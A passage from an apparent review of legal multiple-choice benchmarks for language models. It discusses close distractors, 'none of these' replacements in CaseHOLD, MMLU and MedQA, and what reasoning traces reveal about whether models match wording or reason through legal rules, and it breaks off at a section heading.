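Random guessing would score 25% in both versions, so it can't explain the drops in score. The choice of wrong answers also affects how the models compare. AceGPT is less than one point behind Qwen3-14B in the first version and almost 19 points behind in the second. GPT-4o leads in the first and GPT-4.1 in the second, though GPT-4.1's lead is too small to mean much.

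A modest loss of precision would be enough to produce a fall of this size. If GPT-4o compared the cited article with each of the three wrong ones separately and had to choose correctly every time, it would need to be right in about 97% of comparisons to score 90.4%, and in about 92% to score 76.8%, again assuming independent errors. Similarly, Khan and colleagues could reproduce Laya's accuracy on long lists to within 4.7 points by combining its answers to two-option questions.

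Some of the fall may also come from the answer key. The courts cited three articles per case on average, and an article that closely resembles the cited one could apply to the same facts. A model that picked the similar article would be marked wrong even though its answer might be legally correct.

### Three levels of difficulty in privacy law

Li and colleagues' PrivaCI-Bench has three levels. Its multiple-choice questions are about the flow of personal data in a case, such as who sent the data, who received it and for what purpose. They test whether a model understands the facts, not whether it can decide if the transfer was lawful.

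The distractors come from a large collection of roles and types of data. For the easy questions, the researchers ranked the candidates by their similarity to the correct answer, again using embeddings, and sampled from the bottom of the ranking. For the medium questions they chose at random, and for the hard ones they took candidates from the top. Each level has 49,280 questions. These are the average scores of five models:

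| Law | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 88.3% | 78.0% | 54.7% |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | 91.5% | 85.2% | 65.8% |
| HIPAA (US health data) | 92.1% | 85.8% | 66.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the high scores that models can identify the key elements of a data flow. The easy questions support this only in a loose sense, because a model can answer them with a rough idea of who was involved. On the AI Act questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 96.6% to 59.2% when only the difficulty of the distractors changed.

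As in ALARB, though, a similar option may also be correct. The abstract roles in the AI Act cases include "importer", "operator" and "provider", and the Act's definition of an operator includes both providers and importers. If the correct answer to a question were "importer", "operator" would be a close distractor but also true. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, since three of the researchers checked a sample of the AI Act cases and agreed with 90% of the roles.

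### Telling a matcher from an imperfect reasoner

Close distractors would lower the score of a model that matches, because several options would resemble the text almost equally well. They would also lower the score of a model that reasons but has gaps in its knowledge. In the Ukrainian item on children's legal capacity, a model that matches on general meaning could easily choose "various everyday transactions", but so could a model that identifies the right rule and remembers it imprecisely. If the distractor were about company law instead, neither model would choose it.

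The results don't clearly show that models trained to reason lose less accuracy than other models. A smaller loss might be expected if the falls came mainly from matching. In ALARB, the reasoning model o4-mini lost more than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On the hard GDPR questions in PrivaCI-Bench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.5% and GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 75.8%. However, these models differ in many other ways, and reasoning models can also rely on matching.

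A better control would separate similarity in wording from similarity in law. Suppose a dispute turns on whether a claim came too late, but the facts mainly describe a sales agent's conduct. An article on the duties of agents would share many words with the facts but be irrelevant to the outcome. An article that sets a time limit for a different type of claim would share few words with the facts, but ruling it out would require a legal distinction. An evaluator could write two sets of questions with the same facts and correct articles, using wrong options that are similar in wording in the first set and similar in law in the second. A model that matches words should lose more accuracy on the first set, while one that reasons imperfectly should lose more on the second. A lawyer would have to check that none of the wrong options applies.

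ALARB's distractors can't separate matching from reasoning, because Abu Shairah and colleagues chose them for their similarity to the correct article, not to the facts. However, the embedding search that failed on the full set of articles would be an easy baseline, since it only matches text. Running it on just the four options in each version would show how many questions matching alone can answer, and how far a model's score exceeds that.

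For LEXam, the equivalent control is to ask about each of the five statements separately. This would measure p directly, so the constant-skill calculation could predict the scores at all four lengths without being fitted to any of them. Asking again without the facts of the case would show how much of p depends on applying the law to those facts. If a model still judged 81% of the statements correctly, its score would be little evidence of legal reasoning, no matter how many options the question had.

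## Removing the correct answer and offering "none of these"

Adding distractors leaves the correct answer on the list, so a model can still find it by picking the option that fits best. An evaluator can rule this out by replacing the correct answer with "none of these". A model that derives the answer should then pick "none of these" because its answer is not listed, while a model that looks for the nearest match should pick a distractor.

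*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models choose the option that seems least wrong. When a None option replaced the correct answer in general and medical questions, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever got more than 48.5% right. Raman and colleagues also used a None option in some of their general tests.

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" is a clearer test when a model can calculate the answer, because a model that works out that the answer is 7 can see that 7 isn't listed. In law, a model often has to judge whether an option is close enough to being right, which is also hard for people. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU and found that average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. The drop was only 18% in college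 mathematics but 66% in business ethics. They also cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that models answer differently from people.

### A missing holding in US case law

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports the main legal experiment, which used CaseHOLD's 5,314 test items. Each model first answered the items as published, with five holdings to choose from. A second round added a sixth option, which stated that none of the listed holdings was the one the court had cited the case for.

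In the second round, Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 randomly chosen items with a real holding from another case. Each replacement was the holding with the most similar wording, up to a limit, which is also how CaseHOLD's distractors were chosen. The other 3,644 items kept the correct holding, so a model couldn't do well by always choosing None.

In the item that Demir prints, a court declines to introduce a remedy that "in hindsight appears better for the appellant" and cites a case called *In re Bernal*. The options, slightly reworded, are:

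- A: suppression is the remedy being requested under the Fourth Amendment
- B: in a case about prison conditions, any remedy has to address actual injuries
- C: there is no legitimate basis for distinguishing a claim raised too late from a remedy pursued too late
- D: a retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy
- E: rendition is the remedy when there is no evidence
- F: none of these (the key)

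All six generative models, which are ordinary language models that write their answers, chose C, the replacement. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three of them chose F.

Shared words can't explain the choice of C, because all five holdings contain the word "remedy". C fits because the passage is about a remedy that comes up late in a case. A model that reads the passage well would tend to choose C, and so might a lawyer who couldn't look up *Bernal*. To reject C, a model has to recall what *Bernal* held or judge that the fit isn't close enough. CaseHOLD involves identifying the holding a court cited, not applying it to facts, so choosing None in this test isn't principled reasoning in the full sense either.

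### Two kinds of error

Demir reports two error rates. The wrong-pick rate is how often a model picks a holding when the correct one is missing. The false-abstention rate is how often it chooses None when the correct holding is there. The last column below is calculated from these two rates and shows how many percentage points more often a model chose None when None was right than when None was wrong.

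| Model | Accuracy, original items | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Difference in use of None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 31.4 |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 12.3 |
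| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 43.7 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 49.5 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 29.7 |

The generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one. Jev did so least often, in 30%, but it also chose None in 26% of the items that had a correct holding. Gemini made more wrong picks than Jev but was better at distinguishing items with a correct holding from those without one.

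A low wrong-pick rate can therefore be misleading on its own. The small open model Qwen3-8B had a rate of 21.8%, lower than any model in the table, because it chose None most of the time, including in 58.1% of the items where the correct holding was present. After Demir trained it on items with known answers, its wrong-pick rate rose to 38.1% but its false-abstention rate fell to 7.2%, a much better result overall.

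Ordinary accuracy predicts either rate poorly. Gemini and pplx-decider had nearly the same accuracy on the original items, but when no correct holding was available, pplx-decider picked a wrong one in 56.5% of items and Gemini in 37.8%.

Some wrong picks come from ignorance, since a model that couldn't have found the correct holding can't be expected to notice its absence. Demir removed holdings from a random set of items, so we can estimate how much this explains. GPT-4o-mini would have answered about 32.6% of those items wrongly even with the correct holding on the list. With it removed, the model picked a wrong holding in 85.6% of them, so in at least 53% it could have found the correct holding but chose another when the correct one was gone. This is 79% of the items it could answer. The same calculation gives at least 29% for Gemini and 11% for Jev.

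In those items, the model could find the correct holding by comparing it with the others, but did not reject the others when the correct one was missing. A model that picks the nearest option would behave this way, but so could someone who knows the area of law but not the cited case, particularly on items like the one about *Bernal*.

### Wrong picks and confidence

A model that picks a wrong option may also still have some information that the correct one is missing. Demir could see this in the decision models, which give None a probability even when they choose another option. When pplx-decider's most likely option is taken as its answer, it identifies 43.5% of the items without a correct holding. Choosing None at a lower probability would identify 57.7% and raise false abstentions only from 1.8% to 4.2%. Part of the wrong-pick rate therefore depends on how probable None must be before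 it is chosen.

Demir also measured how well the probabilities separate the two kinds of item, regardless of threshold. For a random pair of items, one without a correct holding and one with it, pplx-decider gives None a higher probability in the first about 89% of the time. The weakest decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, does so 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no separation. Even so, none of the four decision models could do as well as Gemini at the same false-abstention rate.

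A generative model's stated confidence was less informative. In a 1,000-item pilot, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Treating answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 as "None" reduced the wrong picks considerably, but finding such a threshold requires items with known answers.

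Models don't always pick the same wrong answer. Demir tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed with it, and sending the rest to a person. This cut the share of all items ending in a wrong holding from 18.4% to 9.4%, so pplx-decider had given a different answer in about half of Gemini's errors. But the share of items sent for review even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

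Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir scores each method as k × wrong citations + reviews, where k is the weight given to a wrong citation and a lower score is better. If k is 1, Gemini alone and the pair are about equal, at 21.4 and 22.1 per 100 items. If k is 5, the pair is clearly better, at 59.7 against 95.0. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research.

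All these results are for quick answers. Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning setting above none (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting) and made them reply with only an option's letter or the word NONE. Demir doubts that more reasoning would reliably help, citing *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. But tests outside law with a None option, including the medical ones below, suggest that it would.

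### Knowing the case or reading the passage

A model could also do well on CaseHOLD by remembering the cited case, because the opinions are public. Demir checked this on 406 items in their original form, with the correct holding still on the list:

| What the model sees | Gemini 3.8 Flash | pplx-decider | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 88.7% | 90.1% | 70.7% |
| Passage with invented case names and citations | 85.5% | 89.4% | 67.5% |
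| Passage without the cited case's citation | 83.5% | 87.7% | 68.2% |
| Only the cited case's citation | 74.4% | 71.2% | 34.7% |

Guessing would score 20%, so the strongest models clearly know many of these cases. But they hardly need that knowledge when they can read the passage. Across all ten models, replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered scores by at most 5.7 points. This agrees with the CaseHOLD test by Sadhu and colleagues, in which replacing the cited case's name seldom changed a model's choice.

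These checks don't cover the items whose correct holding was removed, where knowing the case may matter more. A model can often choose the best of five holdings from the passage alone, but the passage may not be enough for it to reject a replacement that also fits. Running the invented-name version with a "none of these" option would show whether the better models noticed the missing holding because they remembered the case.

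### Seven formats in law and medicine

Molfetta and colleagues compared a None version with several other changes to the same questions. They used MMLU's three law subjects and three medical ones (Professional Medicine, Anatomy and Clinical Knowledge), and report these averages for two models:

| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | GPT-OSS 120B, law | Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | GPT-OSS 120B, medicine |
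|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 87.3% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| Name the three wrong options | 83.1% | 74.6% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Roman numerals as labels | 88.5% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Key always in the last slot | 88.0% | 80.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| No labels | 86.1% | 72.7% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| None replaces the key | 51.8% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Options only | 65.4% | 59.8% | 52.2% | 48.3% |

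The last two rows matter most. In law, both models did better with the question hidden than with the question visible and "None" as the correct answer, whereas in medicine they did worse with the question hidden. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that patterns in the options inflate legal scores and that the models do not really understand the questions.

They also define an artifact exploitation index, which is meant to measure how much a model relies on such patterns:

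AEI = max(0, INC − NP) / (1 − NP)

INC is the accuracy when the model must name the three wrong options, and NP is the accuracy when None replaces the correct answer. Both are averaged over three settings: no supporting texts, correct texts and misleading texts. The index is 0 if NP is at least as high as INC, and it approaches 1 as INC approaches 1.

The formula can't measure everything the index's name implies. It leaves out the options-only score. A model can also name the three wrong options without checking each one, by finding the best fit and listing the others. INC is therefore close to ordinary accuracy, and the index mainly compares scores with and without the correct answer on the list. Calculated from only the exam scores above, the index for GPT-OSS 120B is about 0.53 in law and 0.63 in medicine. That would mean the model depends more on artifacts in medicine, even though its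 options-only score was lower there and its score fell less when None replaced the correct answer.

### Whether the reversal shows matching

The reversal between the last two formats isn't consistent across subjects. For Gemini, it appears in Professional Law (54.6% with options only, 37.6% with None) and International Law (84.3% and 58.4%), but not in Jurisprudence (57.4% and 59.3%). It also appears in one medical subject, Clinical Knowledge (57.5% and 54.9%). GPT-OSS follows the pattern in all six subjects. Each subject counts equally in the averages, although MMLU has about 1,500 questions in Professional Law and just over 100 in each of the other two law subjects. A few questions can therefore decide the result in Jurisprudence.

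A larger problem is that the two formats are different tasks. With options only, the model has to recognise the correct law among the options, whereas with None as the key it has to reject three plausible statements. Tam and colleagues print an International Law question on the criteria for statehood under the 1933 Montevideo Convention. The key lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the ability to conduct foreign relations. Someone who knows the Convention would recognise this without seeing the question, so a high options-only score in such a subject may simply reflect legal knowledge.

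"None of these" may not be correct after it replaces the original answer. Another question in the same subject asks what "armed attack" means in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The correct answer is that it includes all high-intensity instances of armed force, and one distractor is that it includes terrorist attacks. Once the correct answer is removed, that distractor becomes defensible. Bar questions often ask for the best argument or the most likely result, so if the best option is removed, the second-best becomes the best one left.

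Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen questions and found that only 57% of those in the humanities, a category that includes law, were suitable for a None option. Molfetta and colleagues describe no such screening. If None were correct in only two thirds of the legal questions, a perfect lawyer who chose the defensible alternative in the others would score about 67%. Gemini's score of 51.8% would then be much weaker evidence that it failed to reason.

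Memorisation may also raise the published and options-only scores, because MMLU has been public since 2020. A model that has memorised a correct answer can recognise it in either format, but the memory is less useful when that answer is removed. Ovcharov checked for recall and found little sign that it explained the Ukrainian results, but those checks covered a different exam from MMLU.

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with a None option in MMLU and in a private Spanish university-entrance exam, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The larger loss on MMLU may be due to memory, or to the exams covering different subjects. But since models lost half of their accuracy on questions they had probably never seen, memorised answers can't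 be the main cause of the losses.

Models may also avoid None options for reasons unrelated to the other options. Exams often include one as filler, so a model may have learned from its training data that it is rarely correct. In tests by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the None option in 9% of the MMLU questions where it was correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Avoidance could explain this result, but so could matching, since a model that always picked the nearest distractor would score 0%.

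Two results from Tam and colleagues are better evidence that models avoid the None option. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 49.4% when that option said that none of the options were correct and 37.6% when it said "Answer not found", although the other options were the same. The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included None options. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when None was correct, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when None had replaced a distractor. Training made the model choose None more often in both cases, but the gain was about three times the loss. The original failure was therefore probably due in part to a low tendency to choose None, which training could change without teaching the model much about the subjects.

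### When the model can read the law

LEGAL-LINK-EU, Molfetta and colleagues' own question set, lets an evaluator supply the law that decides the answer. The questions come from 880 pairs of EU legal acts dating from 1953 to 2025, with 161 questions for each of seven relations between acts, such as repealing, correcting or extending the validity of an earlier one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini judged drafts while the researchers refined the instructions. Three other language models then audited a sample of 100 questions.

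One item asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation had entered into force. The new regulation covered saithe, but an older one still governed herring. Models answered such questions from memory, then with both acts supplied, and then with versions of the acts that a language model had altered to point to a wrong answer.

| Model | EU law: no texts | EU law: correct texts | EU law: altered texts | Medicine: no texts | Medicine: correct texts | Medicine: altered texts |
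|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

The medical questions come from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Molfetta and colleagues interpret the low scores with altered texts as undue deference to authority, and note that the larger models were misled more often on legal questions. Their prompt had warned the models that details might be incomplete or misleading.

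The same scores look better for the models on the question of matching. In the fishing example, the altered regulation applies to all fishing voyages and replaces all temporary arrangements, and the provisions on herring have moved elsewhere. A careful reader would conclude that the new regulation governs both fish, but the answer key marks that as wrong. Gemini's 14.0% is well below chance, so the altered texts moved its choices towards particular wrong options. A model that ignored the texts would have scored about the same in all three conditions. Llama's higher score with altered texts may only mean that it used the texts less, since it also gained less from the correct ones. However, a model could follow the texts by matching their wording to an option, so this test has the same limitation as a changed question.

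The comparison with medicine isn't quite fair either. The EU texts are the law the questions are about, while the medical texts are machine-written background to a patient's case. The case itself is unaltered in the question, so following the supplied text is more reasonable for the EU questions than for the medical ones.

The researchers also combined the None option with the correct EU texts. Their charts appear to show almost no loss in accuracy: GPT-OSS 120B scored 92.5% on the standard items and 94.8% when None replaced the correct answer, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% and 67.7%. If so, these models can notice a missing answer when they can read what it should be, and they don't avoid None options in general. Uncertain knowledge of the law would then explain much of the drop on the MMLU law questions. But None was correct in every item of this version, so a model that strongly favored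 None would also have scored well, and only a false-abstention rate could rule that out.

### The medical study and reasoning models

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known None test in medicine, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*). They replaced the correct answer with None in 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician then checked whether None was correct. Only 68 questions passed, which again suggests that many None items are faulty if nobody checks them. The researchers told all six models to reason step by step.

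The table below compares the legal and medical studies. The last column, calculated as for CaseHOLD, gives the smallest possible share of the questions the model originally answered correctly that it got wrong when "None" became the correct answer.

| Questions | Model | Original | None correct | Correct answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (law) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 62.2% | 29% |
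| CaseHOLD (law) | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 14.4% | 79% |
| MMLU (law) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 51.8% | 41% |
| MMLU (law) | GPT-OSS 120B | 77.6% | 46.4% | 40% |
| MMLU (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 62.7% | 32% |
| MMLU (medicine) | GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 70.7% | 22% |
| MedQA (medicine) | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 10% |
| MedQA (medicine) | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 17% |
| MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 43% |

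The two reasoning models in the medical study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less accuracy than the other four. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found something similar on MMLU, where a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72% to 60% and o3-mini from 89% to 65%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model's score should not fall if it truly reasons, because the clinical reasoning stays the same, but that seems too strict, since rejecting every option takes more certainty than choosing the best one. The medical study had only 68 questions, so the sizes of its falls are uncertain. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* points out that it left out newer reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

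Both legal studies limited how much the models could reason. Molfetta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS at its low reasoning setting and limited Gemini to 1,024 thinking tokens, and Demir used the lowest settings available. The drops in accuracy on legal questions may therefore be larger than they would be if the same models had more time to reason. No published study seems to have run a legal "none of these" test at several reasoning settings while also having a lawyer check the questions and leaving the correct answer in some of them.

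## What reasoning traces show about how an option was chosen

The tests so far involve changing an item and inferring from the model's answers how it chose. Reading the model's reasoning trace seems more direct, since the trace appears to show the steps that led to the answer. The most detailed study of multiple-choice traces covers general subjects, not law, and focuses mainly on what models write when the question is hidden.

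### Five ways to answer without the question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test in 285 subjects. The models saw either the question with its answer options or the options alone, and in both cases they answered with and without reasoning first.

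According to the paper's introduction, reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible. The results section lists 25 statistically significant gains with the question and 15 with only the options. Even so, every model beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 0.557 on ARC. GPT-5 Mini wrote longer traces at higher effort settings, but its options-only accuracy rose only slightly. Ovcharov also found at most small gains from extra reasoning on the Ukrainian exam.

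To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 options-only traces from ARC, split evenly between Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently, with 93% agreement. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | What happens in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | The model favours an option that is true in general | Living things need energy to survive |
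| Eliminating | The model rejects options that are false | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming patterns | The model groups the options by a shared property | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The model guesses the question, then answers it | It is probably about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | The model relies on something unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

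The paper describes shallow cues as less common than the other kinds of strategy, but gives the frequencies only in a chart. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high when the trace contained a shallow cue. On MMLU, no strategy significantly predicted success or failure.

When a model tried to infer the question and chose the correct answer, the question it guessed matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model guessed that the question was which resource is renewable, and chose trees.

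That gap could arise whether the model inferred the question before choosing an option or chose first and then invented a question to justify its choice. Two questions with the same meaning normally have the same answer, so a question invented to fit a wrong option would almost never match the real one, while one invented to fit the correct option would match much more often.

### Why the facts of a case matter

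Balepur, Desai and Rudinger consider most of these strategies less problematic than shallow cues. Recalling facts and eliminating false statements require knowledge the test is meant to measure, and inferring a missing question can take more skill than answering it. Students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. The researchers therefore suggest reading the traces before treating a high options-only score as a sign of a flaw in the test.

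Traces can also help to repair an item. In one ARC question, the task was to choose the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

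The argument is weaker for legal questions about a particular case. In the BusinessMart example, a model shown four states might guess that the question is about a company's principal place of business, but it could not tell which state is correct without knowing where the officers work. In the Ukrainian item, a model that inferred the topic and chose the option that holds at any age would have found the issue and the rule without applying the rule to the facts.

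If the exam tests knowledge of the code, a model that infers the question from the answer options deserves at least part of the credit. Inferring the question takes more knowledge than using a shallow cue, but it still bypasses the task if the exam is meant to test whether the model can apply the code to facts.

### Which step of a legal answer fails

A trace shows the steps a model wrote down, but not where it needed help. To find that out, Calais and colleagues gave models the steps of expert solutions to Brazilian bar questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these steps by sorting law professors' explanations from an exam-preparation website into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. The researchers also added a stage that gave only the number of the relevant law, to separate knowing which law applies from knowing what it says.

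The averages below are calculated from their published scores. They count GPT-5.2 four times, once for each reasoning setting.

| What the model has seen so far | Average of all 17 | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 71% | 85% | 61% | 52% |
| Empty template for the five steps | 69% | 87% | 61% | 49% |
| Facts added | 69% | 87% | 61% | 49% |
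| Issue added | 72% | 87% | 66% | 51% |
| Number of the law added | 72% | 89% | 67% | 51% |
| Text of the rules added | 86% | 98% | 88% | 66% |
| Application added | 92% | 99% | 97% | 76% |
| Conclusion added | 93% | 99% | 98% | 74% |

The text of the rules made the largest difference, about 14 points on average. The facts added almost nothing, unsurprisingly, since they were already in the question. The issue helped only slightly, perhaps because models usually identify it themselves or because the options had already pointed to it. The number of the law hardly helped either, so models seem to struggle mainly with remembering what the law says.

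Errors by Jurema-7B, a small model trained on Brazilian law, fit this explanation. Misstated rules were by far the most common problem in the errors the researchers examined. In one case, the model concluded that advertising aimed at children isn't abusive if they can easily recognise it as advertising. Under the actual rule, advertising is abusive if it exploits children's lack of judgement, whether or not they recognise it.

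The weak step also varies by area of law. In criminal law, average accuracy rose from 54% to 65% when models were given the rules, and to 82% when they were also given the application. Many models therefore still had trouble applying a rule they were given. In electoral law, the rules raised accuracy from 53% to 83%, and adding the application did not raise it further.

However, the jump after the rules appear doesn't prove that the models applied them to the facts. The experts had selected the rules that decide the question, and the correct option may repeat some of the rules' wording, so a model could match the two. Showing the rules and options without the facts would reveal how much of the gain comes from matching. Matching isn't always easy, since Qwen2.5 7B missed about a quarter of the questions even when it had the expert's conclusion.

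### Matching the words of a rule or following its logic

Psychologists can separate these two explanations without reading a trace. In Wason's selection task, a person sees four cards and decides which to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood, and the visible sides show "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The correct cards are "blood" and "no gloves", because only they could reveal a violation. Someone who just matches words will choose "blood" and "gloves".

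If the rule instead forbids gloves when there is blood, the correct cards are "blood" and "gloves", which are also the cards that matching words would select. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that obey the rule, would lead someone to choose "blood" and "no gloves". Comparing obligations with prohibitions can therefore distinguish matching from both logic and confirmation bias.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 160 such problems in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Half the problems used obligations or prohibitions, and half used arbitrary rules about things like numbers and letters. The researchers left out permissions, because nobody can violate a rule that only allows something. The rules were invented, so the study doesn't test real law.

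The small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b turned over the card that could reveal a violation in 92.5% of the prohibitions but only 47.5% of the obligations, as expected if it were matching words. A test with only prohibitions would have missed most of this weakness. Of the other three reasoning models, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss got every obligation and prohibition right, and the two Qwen3 models scored at least 97.5%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. One of the Qwen3 models is smaller than gpt-oss-20b, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, also turned over the right card in only 47.5% of the obligations.

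One rule required a lawyer to file a document if a car was *not* in front of the building. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B chose the card with the car in front, apparently ignoring "not". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on obligations and prohibitions from 62.5% to 83.8%, but lowered Gemma's from 77.5% to 62.5%. Writing out the steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model follows the logic of a rule.

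### A coding sheet for legal traces

Evaluators who read legal traces need a consistent way to record what they find. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, scores whether each of four steps occurs and how complete it is. Multiple-choice traces need further questions about how the model uses the options:

| Question | Sign of principled reasoning | Sign of semantic matching |
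|---|---|---|
| When does the rule appear? | Before any option | After an option has become the favourite, or never |
| Is the rule correct? | It matches the law in force | It is wrong, or only a familiar legal phrase |
| What does the trace do with the decisive facts? | It ties each one to an element of the rule | It omits them or only repeats them |
| Why does the model reject the other options? | They misstate the law or don't fit the facts | They sound too absolute or look like the odd one out |
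| Which option does the trace support without its last line? | The chosen one | Another one, several or none |

A model can have good reason to mention an option early in its trace, for instance if the question asks which of four arguments is best. Shallow remarks matter less if they come late. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read traces for complete questions, they found that the model mostly used shallow cues to check its answer after solving the problem. Gong and colleagues found a similar difference between traces on a belief test, where the model moved between the options when it could see them.

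Coders should also agree more readily on specific questions than on general impressions. In *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), people read reasoning traces for general knowledge questions after the final answers had been removed from the traces. They agreed more on which answer a trace supported (0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether its reasoning was coherent (0.39).

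The sheet can be useless if the prompt dictates the form of the trace. The legal prompt in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) requires the model to cover the facts, issue, rule and application before eliminating wrong answers, so a trace that states the rule first shows only that the model followed instructions. The bar exam prompt in *EvidenceRL* (2026) requires the model to give the answer letter before it explains the link between the rule and the facts. Unless the model has already done hidden reasoning, that explanation comes too late to affect the choice.

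The two traces below are invented. Both are for the bar question about the defendant who takes a yearly holiday in State A and objected to its jurisdiction a week after her first answer to the claim. The options concerned waiver (A), delivery within 100 miles of the courthouse (B), minimum contacts (C, the correct answer) and delivery to her home (D).

> Invented trace 1: A defendant can add this objection by amending her answer within 21 days. This defendant amended after a week, so she is in time. The court also needs a sufficient link between her, the claim and State A. The accident was in State C, and a yearly holiday is unrelated to it, so that link is missing. A is wrong because she amended in time. B relies on a rule for parties who join a case later. D is wrong because papers can reach a defendant in other ways. The answer is C.

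> Invented trace 2: These options are about waiver, distance, contacts and delivery. "Minimum contacts" is the usual phrase when a defendant comes from another state, and this question mentions three states. B and D look like technical distractors. A sounds too strict. The answer is C.

Both traces reach the correct answer, C. The first states the rules before mentioning an option, connects the week to the deadline and the holiday to the required link, and rejects the other options on legal grounds. The second starts from the options, never states a rule, and rejects three options for how they look or sound. It uses the facts only to count the states, which has no legal significance. Both traces would still support C if their last line were removed, so that test doesn't distinguish them.

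The traces also suggest different predictions about how the model would answer if the facts changed. If the defendant had amended her answer after 30 days without permission, the objection would have come too late and A would be correct. A model that used the reasoning in the first trace should switch to A, while one that used the reasoning in the second should stay with C. An evaluator can check this by asking the changed question, without trusting either trace.

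### Why a trace cannot settle the cause

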